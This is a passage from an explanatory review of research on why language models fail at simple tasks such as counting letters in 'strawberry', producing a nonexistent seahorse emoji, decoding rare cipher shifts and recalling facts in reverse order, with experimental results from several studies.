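Xu and Ma rejected two other popular conjectures. The first was that models have seen too little character-level text. When film reviews and tweets were spelled out character by character, however, the models judged the sentiment almost as accurately as before. The second was that words with many different letters are harder, based on a mathematical limit that depends on embedding size. The number of distinct letters had no clear effect, but accuracy fell as words grew longer than about ten letters. Extra training on mathematics or programming did not help models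 answer directly, though the programming models solved the tasks when told to write code. Written reasoning helped most, bringing GPT-4o's accuracy close to 100%.

These refutations are too strong. Ordinary words rarely reach a model as single-letter tokens, so the forced split exposes the letters but makes the word unfamiliar, and the two effects may cancel out. The sentiment test is also inconclusive, because a model can reassemble "g r e a t" into "great" without counting letters. The experiment does show that hidden letters are not the only obstacle, since the models miscounted even when the letters were visible.

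Two differences in method also reduce the conflict with Zhang and colleagues. Their largest gains came when models followed instructions to count step by step, a condition that Xu and Ma's comparison did not include. Zhang and colleagues also used random strings, and a model has had little reason to learn the spelling of a chunk like "abaa", and far fewer chances to learn it than the spelling of "berry".

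Fu and colleagues asked eight models to list each letter and its count for 10,000 unaltered words, and marked a word as wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and the four smallest models failed on 63% to 74%. Errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30) and more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72).

Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice in the same token, like the r's in "berry", with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The error rates were similar, although repeats within one token should be much harder to count if the main problem were identifying letters inside a token. Models seldom listed letters that were not in the word, and they were usually right about letters that occurred once. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong counts were too low.

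Similar error rates can still have different causes. A model may miscount one word because it never learned that "berry" has two r's, and another because it knows each token's letters but fails to add them up. Fu and colleagues mention both possibilities and a third, that models favour counts of zero and one because most letters occur in a word once or not at all. Their prompt may also have affected the results. It asked for a list of letters, which is partly a spelling exercise, and its worked example was "strawberry" itself, with the t left out.

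A larger study the following year, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), helps explain the disagreement. Uzan and Pinter object that inserting separators makes the text longer and unlike anything in training. They instead tested seven models on unaltered strings of four to ten characters, drawn from a pool of 175,000. The models had to say how often a letter occurs in a string, or where it first or last occurs. In "cinnamon", for example, the last n is at position 7, counting from 0.

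Counting a letter was the easiest task, with an average accuracy of 77%, compared with 44% for finding its first position and 32% for finding its last. For counting, the number of tokens had almost no relation to accuracy (an average correlation of −0.05), and the true count mattered more (−0.31). For the position questions, the length of the token containing the letter was the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors among the properties tested, with correlations of about −0.25. In some weaker models, the letter's place in the word mattered more.

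This difference makes sense if a token's vector records which letters the token contains better than it records their order. Detecting an n in "cinnamon" requires only the information that one of its tokens contains an n. Locating the last n also requires its position within its token and the number of letters in the tokens before it. Uzan and Pinter's correlations are modest and cannot prove that long tokens cause the errors, but they suggest that other questions about letters show the effect more clearly than "strawberry", the standard example of a tokenization failure.

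### How a model can know letters it never sees

A network that receives only code numbers can still spell to some extent. Uzan and Pinter cite two 2022 studies of this ability. Itzhak and Levy found that models trained on ordinary tokens could recover correct spellings, which suggests that the token embeddings contain information about letters. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes to detect individual characters in the embeddings, and attributed the models' knowledge of characters to the different ways a tokenizer splits related strings.

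Suppose "berry" is a single token, but a misspelling such as "berrry" or an unusual capitalization is split into smaller pieces, some of them single letters. The surrounding text is still about fruit, so treating the pieces and the whole token alike helps a model predict that text. Training text also contains spelled-out words, as in dictionaries and crossword solutions. From many such cases, the model can learn which letters go with a token. It would have fewer chances to learn this for tokens that rarely occur in training.

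Conde and colleagues show that a model can learn to use more of this knowledge without a change to its tokenizer. They gave GPT-4o extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on counting the r's in 7,790 words, then tested it on a different set of the same size. Its error rate for r fell from 15.25% to 0.74%.

Fine-tuning on the letter r reduced the model's error rate for m from 11.8% to 1.6%, but for the letter a only from 13.0% to 12.6%. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. This cannot fully explain the results, because knowing the number of r's in each token doesn't help with other letters. The model must already have had information about m's that it was not using well. Fine-tuning on the letter a reduced errors for all three letters, so the transfer depends on which letter is used for fine-tuning.

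Xu and Ma's fine-tuning of Llama 3 had narrower benefits. Training it to count a given letter raised its accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting distinct letters fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, so it had not learned a general ability to read the letters in a token.

If Kaushal and Mahowald are right about where spelling knowledge comes from, deliberately varying how the tokenizer splits words during training should produce a model that spells better. So should including each token's spelling in its embedding. The most direct test would compare two models trained from scratch on the same text, one with ordinary tokens and one with a changed tokenizer. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports that changes to tokenizers or network design that help new models with numbers often cannot be applied to trained models. For trained models, the most dependable remedies are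 fine-tuning on varied examples and help during answering, such as written steps.

### The seahorse emoji

The vocabulary also limits what a model can write. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse, but many chatbots have responded as if it did. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 struggling to answer and Claude doing little better. Typically a model writes that the emoji exists, produces a horse or a tropical fish, flags the mistake and tries again, sometimes many times.

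The AI researcher Theia Vogel examined this in 2025 with the logit lens, which shows the tokens ranked highest at a middle layer. According to Spicker's account of the results in *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), the model builds a vector in its late layers that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". This works when the emoji exists, but here no output matches the combination. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang's explanation that the output layer compares the vector with every available token, and the closest one is a fish.

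As a toy example, suppose the last layer produces a vector with three entries: 1 for "sea creature", 1 for "horse-like" and 2 for "emoji". To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry by the matching entry in that token's own vector and adds the results.

| Possible output | Its entries | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
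| Seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

The fish and the horse tie for the highest available score. Softmax compares the available scores only with one another, so the probabilities don't show that a better match is missing. After the model outputs the fish, it receives the fish as input and can detect that it is not a seahorse. But the request has not changed, so the next attempt can easily fail in the same way.

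None of this explains why the model expects a seahorse emoji to exist. duncan.dev's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes two suggestions from Vogel's post of the same title. One is that the training text includes comments from the many people who wrongly remember such an emoji. The other is that models may infer that it exists, as people do, because Unicode has so many other sea animals. A proposal to add a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

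Vogel's account also predicts that other plausible but missing emoji should produce the same kind of near miss, with substitutes close in meaning to the one requested. Because their vectors differ, different models should produce different substitutes, and Spicker reports that they do. Replacing the seahorse part of the internal vector with "dolphin" should produce a correct dolphin emoji. Testing this would require activation patching rather than the logit lens.

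Spicker argues that no amount of factual training would fix the problem, because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only the output is missing. But the belief that the emoji exists is a factual error. A model that had learned that the emoji doesn't exist could say so and would not need to build the vector. Spicker also extends the account to "ununderstandable", a rare word that models reportedly deny is a word. The comparison is weak, because a model can always write an English word using smaller tokens.

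The same reasoning shows that the seahorse emoji failure has a different cause from the "strawberry" failure. Byte-level tokenizers can encode any Unicode character, one byte at a time if necessary, so a model can produce an emoji that has no token of its own. It cannot produce a seahorse emoji because Unicode does not include one. A model that read and wrote single characters would have the same problem.

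### Errors that remain when the letters are visible

Models newer than those in the 2024 experiments, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, can spell out even invented words and count their letters while still receiving text as tokens, which rules out the strong claim. The weak claim has held up better. Larni and colleagues found that models handle random strings better than English words of the same length, which may support the weak claim, since random strings tend to split into shorter tokens.

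But tokenization leaves many errors unexplained, including those that come from difficulty keeping count. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of immediate answers was close to chance even though every letter was visible. Models also count lists of random strings more easily than lists of words, even though the strings take up more tokens.

Zhang and colleagues found another pattern that the split into tokens cannot explain. They made strings of 80 to 100 letters from z, b, r and e, with each letter equally likely and every letter its own token. GPT-4o mini counted z, the rarest of the four in English, correctly 61.6% of the time and e, the most common, only 51.9%, with b and r in between. Fu and colleagues had also found more errors for common letters, which they attributed to those letters being repeated more often within a word. That cannot be the reason here, because all four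 letters appeared about equally often. Zhang and colleagues guess that the embeddings of common letters carry more unrelated information, which interferes with the attention heads, but they did not test this.

The decimal error in Sandoval's Llama model depended on the prompt format, even though the tokenizer splits the two numbers the same way each time. The chunks 11 and 8 may make the error possible, but something else must determine when it occurs. Tokenization explains even less about the car-wash question or the reversal curse, since neither requires the model to use the characters within a token.

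Even in letter counting, poor access to the letters could explain why a model is unsure of the count, but not the consistent preference for "1" that Datta and colleagues found in the Qwen and Gemma base models. One possible cause of that preference is how often different numbers appear in training text.

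## Studies linking errors to the frequency of tasks and answers in training text

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) develops a general account of how the frequency of text affects which simple questions language models get wrong. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The "embers" are traces of this training that still affect a model when people use it for other tasks, such as counting.

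McCoy and colleagues began with the training goal, derived three predictions from it, and then chose tasks to test them:

- Models should do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones.
- They should do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text.
- They should sometimes do worse when the input is improbable, but this effect should be weaker.

The predictions are comparative: some questions should be harder than others, but none need be impossible.

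### Why improbable answers should be harder

A text predictor should choose the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output), the *prior*, is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. P(input | output), the *likelihood*, measures how well the output fits the input. If a task has only one correct answer, every other answer should have a likelihood of zero, and the prior should make no difference. But a network's estimates are imperfect, so it gives several answers a nonzero likelihood, and the prior affects which one it outputs.

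Suppose a model has to count the letters in a list of 29, and the number 30 is eight times as common in text as 29. The model's reading of the list fits 29 twice as well as 30. If these are the only candidates, 29 gets a weight of 2 × 1 = 2 and 30 gets 1 × 8 = 8, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 80%. If the list has 30 letters and the evidence is equally good, the weights are 16 for 30 and 1 for 29, so the model gives the correct answer a probability of 94%.

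Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is also how components contribute to logits. The evidence adds about 0.7 to the logit of "29", and the prior adds about 2.1 to the logit of "30". The toy example of two competing components has the same structure. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the result of combining a prior and a likelihood, not that models calculate the two separately.

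The other two predictions follow from the likelihood. A model trained on few examples of a task will poorly estimate how inputs relate to outputs, so the prior will have more influence on its answers. Rare inputs can cause the same problem, but networks usually handle new inputs that resemble their training data. If the model can get almost no information from the input, it should produce common text. For example, GPT-4 decoded one coded sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

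### Experiments with improbable answers

In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attempted eleven tasks without being asked to write out their reasoning. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums.

The researchers varied the probability of the answer using 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They also shuffled the words to make an even less probable version. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the decoding rule was the same throughout.

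GPT-4 showed the same pattern when reversing the order of a list of words. It was right 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was a shuffled one. The difference was smaller when it formed a word from the first letters of seven others, where it was right 76% of the time for common words and 67% for rare ones.

As predicted, the models also erred toward more probable text. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely word, then encoded the sentence in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded "chanted for security reasons" as "changed for security reasons", and "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". Both models produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. Random decoding mistakes would rarely turn one sensible word into another that fits the sentence better.

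In the same project, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 counts 30 letters far more reliably than 29. From 1 to 100, larger numbers tend to be rarer in text, but longer lists are also harder to count. To separate these effects, the researchers compared numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours with the numbers one or two above and below. Both groups therefore had the same average list length, and accuracy was still much higher for the common numbers.

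McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) also ran the same tests on Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Accuracy at counting words often jumped at multiples of 10. For every model except Llama 3, accuracy correlated more strongly with the frequency of the correct number than with its size. In GPT-4, the correlations were 0.84 for frequency and 0.70 for size.

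### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of task frequency by pairing common tasks with rare ones that follow nearly the same procedure. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13: 51% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Join one letter from each of seven words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
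| Calculate a linear function | 9/5 × x + 32: 33% | 7/5 × x + 31: 0% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Move initial consonants and add an ending | Pig Latin, "-ay": 39% | Invented version, "-uv": 13% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it appear all over the internet. The rare function has no special use.

Difficulty doesn't explain the cipher results well. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, and anyone who can do both should also manage a shift of 2. But tutorials tend to use a shift of 1, the simplest example, or 3, the shift that Julius Caesar used.

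Sorting numbers provides a useful check. In C4, a large public collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but mentions of ascending and descending order are similarly common. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in either direction (82% and 80%).

The letter-joining comparison is harder to interpret because a token's vector may make its first letter easier to extract than its second. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so it had learned their letters, but picking out the second letter without writing out the word is a different task.

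Frequency also does not explain some of the cipher results. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents from C4. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method. But its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13.

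### Improbable inputs

The test of input frequency required the models to encode sentences. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences in rot-13 and 11% of shuffled ones. Input probability did not significantly affect its accuracy at reversing lists, writing Pig Latin or joining first letters.

Rot-13 also allows a direct comparison between the effects of input and output probability, because encoding and decoding are the same operation. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by 13 twice returns the original text. GPT-4 was correct on 51% of ordinary sentences when decoding them into English, but on only 21% when encoding them into gibberish. The probability of the output evidently affected accuracy more than the probability of the input did.

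Input frequency had a large effect when the task was to give a public figure's birthday. GPT-4 was right for 99% of the people whose names appear most often online and 23% of those whose names appear least often. A birthday cannot be worked out from a name, so the model has to learn each one separately. By contrast, a model can reverse a list of words it has rarely seen together.

### Models that reason first

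Written reasoning improves accuracy on these tasks but doesn't remove the effects of probability. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on decoding shift ciphers one letter at a time, using single words of seven letters and two tokens. GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy across the 25 possible shifts, but scored zero on most of them when it didn't write out the steps. Varying the probability of the decoded word moved GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%.

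Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again between shifts of 20 and 25, where a model can move a few letters forwards instead of many backwards. A shift of 13 is the hardest by this measure, because it is equally far in both directions, but accuracy jumped there, as one would expect if familiarity with the task also helps. Prabhakar and colleagues could see the effects of difficulty, task frequency and answer probability within one simple task.

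GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same problem used numbers instead of letters, so it could carry out the steps. Words may introduce the bias because each decoded letter changes the probability of the next. After s, t and a, for example, y is a likely next letter in ordinary text, even if the correct decoding is a different letter.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the original tests on a preview of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The preview did much better than older models, particularly on rare tasks. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

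The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, perhaps because both were too easy for o1. McCoy and colleagues therefore made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with i. The model then did substantially better with alphabetical order than with reverse order. It decoded text shifted by 12 or 13 letters about equally well when the answers were probable sentences, but did better with 13 when they were improbable.

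OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens the model used, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. The model used more tokens for improbable answers in all four tasks they tested. It also used far more to join the second letters of words than the first letters, even though its accuracy was 99.9% and 100% respectively. Frequency can therefore affect how many tokens a model uses even when its answers are almost always right.

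Tests of newer models are less direct. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) gave GPT-5 short programs in either a conventional form or one that went against expectations. GPT-5 needed more tokens for the unconventional form, and its accuracy on that form stayed lower even with a larger token allowance. This resembles the o1 result, but the paper did not measure how often each form occurs in training text.

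*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests five leading models on programming languages invented mostly for amusement. Public repositories in these languages are 340 to more than 60,000 times rarer than those in Python. The languages can in principle express the same algorithms, but they are awkward to use, so a low score could reflect their rarity, their difficulty or both. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes how agents can work around a language's unfamiliarity by writing programs that produce other programs, which can replace much of an unfamiliar task with a familiar one.

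### Searching the training text

The companies behind GPT and Claude do not publish their training text, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from public collections. For some open models, researchers can search the actual training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection.

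Razeghi et al. (2022) counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Given two worked examples, GPT-J was right 36% of the time. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, which GPT-J did much better at, the gap was 17 points. Even the least common numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile.

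Smaller numbers tend to be both more common and easier to multiply, so size may account for part of the gap. Size is a weaker explanation for the difference between 23 and 24. GPT-J did more than 20 points better when multiplying by 24, which is more common, but 24 also has more factors and appears in more familiar products. Razeghi and colleagues state that they are not making a causal claim.

The gap disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years. With eight worked examples, it was right 99.6% of the time, whether the numbers were common or rare. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to put a zero at the end of the number. This fits the Bayesian account, because a model that applies a rule reliably has little uncertainty, so a prior has little effect on its answer.

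*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) traced a preference for particular digits in more detail. In many kinds of real-world data, the first digits of numbers follow Benford's law. A number starts with digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The digits in a 22-terabyte collection used to train the open OLMo models are similarly skewed towards small values.

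In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to double the last number in a list ending "2.95, 1.81, 8.26" and named 1.81 as the last number. It was more accurate on such lists when the digits it had to output were 1 or 2 than when they were 8 or 9.

Shao and colleagues then built seven sets of arithmetic problems in which every digit appeared equally often in the correct answers. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B produced, when the correct share was 10%. The skew toward small digits was stronger when they counted only the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer.

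The logit lens showed that the preference for 1 emerged mainly in the last few layers, where the MLP blocks seemed to contribute most of it. An MLP block consists of many neurons, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream, scaled according to the input. Shao and colleagues measured which digits each neuron's vector favours. Added together, these preferences had a correlation of 0.95 with the frequencies of the ten digits in the OLMo text.

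To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers ablated the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1 while a model was writing numbers. In Mistral-7B, this cut the share of 1s from 21.6% to 10.7% on a root-finding task, but accuracy stayed below 1%. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablation corrected about 5% of all answers to one set of equations, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, so the ablation must also have made almost as many correct answers wrong.

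These neurons affect how often a model writes 1, but they explain only a small share of its arithmetic errors. The experiment also does not show where the preference comes from. Shao and colleagues mostly tested models that were not trained on the OLMo collection, and acknowledge that only controlled changes to training could show that digit frequencies caused the bias.

These results may explain why some models default to "1" when counting letters, since Datta and colleagues also trace much of that error to late MLP blocks. But the small Llama models that Datta and colleagues studied had no such default, even though Shao and colleagues found a bias towards small digits in Llama models too. A general preference for small digits evidently does not determine a model's answer in every task.

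### Which frequency matters

For the strawberry question, task frequency is how often training text shows people counting letters, input frequency is how often "strawberry" appears, and answer frequency is how often "2" and "3" appear in similar contexts. Readers can easily mistake a study of one of these for evidence about another.

Fu and colleagues found almost no correlation between letter-counting errors and the frequency of the word (−0.05 to 0.02) or its tokens (−0.15 to −0.08). This is evidence against an effect of input frequency, which McCoy and colleagues expected to be weak in such tasks. This analysis does not test whether models prefer common answers.

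A preference for common answers is hard to test by having models count letters in ordinary words. The most common counts are also the easiest, so the preference looks much like a failure to add up the letters. Long lists make the two easier to separate, because a count of 30 can be compared with the less common counts of 29 and 31, which are almost equally difficult.

Answer frequency seems to predict the wrong result for the reversal curse. GPT-4 failed to identify Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although his name is far more common than hers and a strong prior should have helped. The rarity of her name as an input fits the error better, as does the possibility that text rarely states the fact with the mother named first. For 9.11 and 9.8, the relevant frequency may be how often text places 9.11 after 9.8, as lists of software versions and Bible verses do.

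### From correlation to mechanism

Even when a study considers the right kind of frequency, its measure of that frequency can be misleading. For example, a programming language's popularity is only a rough guide to how much good code in it a model saw in training. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini and several Llama models sometimes did better in less widely used languages.

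A correlation also doesn't show how the model computes its answers. Ku and colleagues place the argument about embers at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem a system solves rather than the procedure it uses. A preference for common answers could come from neurons that always favour them, attention heads that copy too little information from the input, or both. These mechanisms could produce identical answers but would respond differently to patching and ablation.

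The argument can still predict errors without identifying a mechanism. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 learned from internet text could have guessed that it would do worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 3, or turn "owl" into "own". To establish that frequency causes such errors, researchers would have to change how often something appears in the training text and retrain the model. Razeghi and colleagues recommend such experiments, as do Shao and colleagues.

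## Training experiments on facts that cannot be recalled in reverse

Research on the reversal curse uses controlled experiments, which work on frequency mostly lacks. Researchers invent people so that they can control exactly what information about them appears in a model's training data and in which order. They then test what the model can recall.

### Teaching a model about invented people

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random. In 30 of the facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The researchers wrote 30 versions of each fact without changing its order and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. They also included 30 facts in both orders so that the model could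 learn that such sentences are reversible.

The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly when the questions used new wording.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Answers had to match the expected words exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name, and this partly explains the 50%.

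A model could score zero despite partial learning, so the researchers also checked whether training had made the right name more probable. They gave the model a description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. None of the 12 training runs, which covered four model sizes, showed a statistically significant difference. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one.

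None of the other changes tested helped, including different training settings, a Llama model, and a larger set of 40,000 documents. The failure also occurred with instructions. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" later gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, but accuracy was below 7% when the instructions put the answer before the question.

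Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences differs from a model's original training, but Berglund and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual training documents affected the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Documents that presented a fact in the same order as the question had far more influence than those that presented it in reverse.

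### Facts in the prompt and facts about real families

Like GPT-4, GPT-3 could reverse a fact that was in the prompt. Given a sentence about an invented celebrity, models of all four sizes were right 100% of the time, except that the smallest scored 96.7% in one direction. With both names in the prompt, attention heads can copy either one to the answer. A fact learned in training is available only through the model's weights, and something in the question has to trigger its recall. (Reversing a list of words, one of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, also uses text in the prompt.)

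The test on real celebrities is less controlled. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities and obtained 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Because GPT-4 had supplied these pairs itself, its accuracy at naming the parents in them was necessarily 100%. Its accuracy at naming the children was 33%, so the drop is from 100% rather than from its overall 79% accuracy at naming parents. The 33% is also a lenient measure, because the researchers asked each question ten times and counted it as correct if at least one answer was right.

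Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text mentioned each family, or in which order the names appeared. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Llama models not trained to withhold such information showed a similar gap, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Song lyrics are another test, because people nearly always write them in order. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the US anthem comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". It gave the line about the rockets' red glare, which is one line too early. When given the correct line and asked what comes next, it answered correctly.

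The Tom Cruise question, like the strawberry one, is now too famous to be a good test of new models.

### When "B is A" does not follow

One objection to this line of research is that many sentences of the form "A is B" have no valid reverse. Tom Cruise is an actor, but it does not follow that an actor is Tom Cruise. Family relations can cause the same problem. A mother may have several children, so a model that is asked to name her child and gives a celebrity's sibling instead of the celebrity has not made a mistake. Berglund and colleagues repeated each question partly to allow for this.

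The objection weakens the evidence from the celebrity percentages more than the evidence from the controlled results. Berglund and colleagues intended each invented description to fit only one person, and several later studies explicitly use one-to-one relations. The reverse does follow in these cases, yet models given ordinary training still score near zero on it. The models also reversed the invented facts easily when the facts appeared in the prompt, so they did not treat the reverse as invalid.

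A subtler version of the objection is that language models predict what people write rather than what is true. A model might have learned that B is A but assign the sentence a low probability because people rarely phrase it that way. Berglund and colleagues accept that their tests cannot rule this out, but reply that people often state a fact in both orders, even within one document, so a good predictor of text should give the reverse a higher probability after training on the original.

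In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the meaning of an inverse relation from the order of the names. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the training text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", and for others only the first sentence.

The question "Who is the son of A?" requires a model to connect "father" with "son", but A still comes before B, as in training. Under suitable training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question put B first. The models had learned how the two relations correspond, so the order of the names was the main obstacle. (In a real family B might be a daughter, but here the researchers controlled who the children were.)

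### Changing what the model has to predict

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested whether the failure comes from next-token training, in which a model never has to predict an earlier name from a later description.

The researchers used GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks. In blank filling, the model restores a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides of it. They also fine-tuned Llama models to restore hidden tokens while attending to both earlier and later tokens, though these models still answered questions from left to right. All the models learned Berglund and colleagues' invented facts from sentences that put the name first.

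| Model | Training | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-2B | Blank filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-10B | Blank filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-7B | Adapted blank filling | 69.7% | 68.3% |

The comparison within each GLM model is strong evidence because the starting model and the facts are the same. It rules out the explanation that the facts are too hard to learn in reverse.

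The Llama models adapted for blank filling still rarely produced the right answer when the facts began with the description and the question asked for the description from the name, although they gave that answer a higher probability. Lv and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary text that a person can fit many descriptions, so the correct description competes with other plausible continuations even when the fact is one-to-one.

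BERT, an older type of model that reads text in both directions, also seemed to avoid the reversal curse. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and Wang, 2023) reports accuracy of about 99% in reverse, compared with almost zero for GPT-3. But BERT only had to label sentences as true or false, so guessing would score 50%, while GPT-3 had to produce the name.

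The false sentences were also easy to spot. Wu and colleagues made them by replacing the original names with 30 new ones, and used the same new names in training and testing, so BERT could succeed by learning which names appear in false sentences, without connecting any name to a description. In a later experiment on sets of names, they found that BERT tended to reject sentences containing unfamiliar names, regardless of their logic.

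Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, gave BERT a fairer test by asking it to recall the missing name. They trained BERT-Large to restore hidden words in sentences about invented celebrities, and the training data stated many of the facts in both orders. When tested in reverse on facts it had seen in only one order, BERT-Large was right 86.4% of the time. Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model, scored 45.0% when each training sentence followed a copy of itself with some words hidden. It scored near zero with ordinary next-token training.

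The researchers then trained BERT without ever hiding the name that the reverse question would ask for, and accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this. BERT could still attend to the whole sentence, so reading in both directions is not enough. Training also has to make the model predict the missing name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines another group of models that learn by restoring hidden text.

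### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues kept next-token prediction but changed the training text. Their method, *reverse training*, trains the model on each document twice, once as written and once in reverse. Reversing a sentence such as "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" puts her name before his, so the model has to predict his name after hers.

For longer names, the method works only if the reversal keeps each name intact. In a test with invented one-to-one pairs, reversing the order of all the words gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping the names whole gave 100% for both. Word-by-word reversal trains the model on "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which it then has to connect with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

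When questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities asked for a name, reverse training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0% to 89.7%. Reversing random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised it to 99.0%. When the questions asked for a description, reversal that kept only names whole raised accuracy from 4.0% to just 6.0%, because it did not keep the longer descriptions intact. Reversing chunks raised it to 70.0%.

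These results show that models can learn reversible facts by predicting the next token if the text presents the facts in a useful order. They do not show that the models have learned to reverse a fact seen in only one order.

The benefit was smaller when the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on ordinary text. When given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts to name the child, the standard model succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. Both models processed two trillion tokens, but half of the reverse-trained model's tokens were reversed copies. The reverse-trained model averaged 47.6 on nine standard tests, compared with 49.4 for the standard model.

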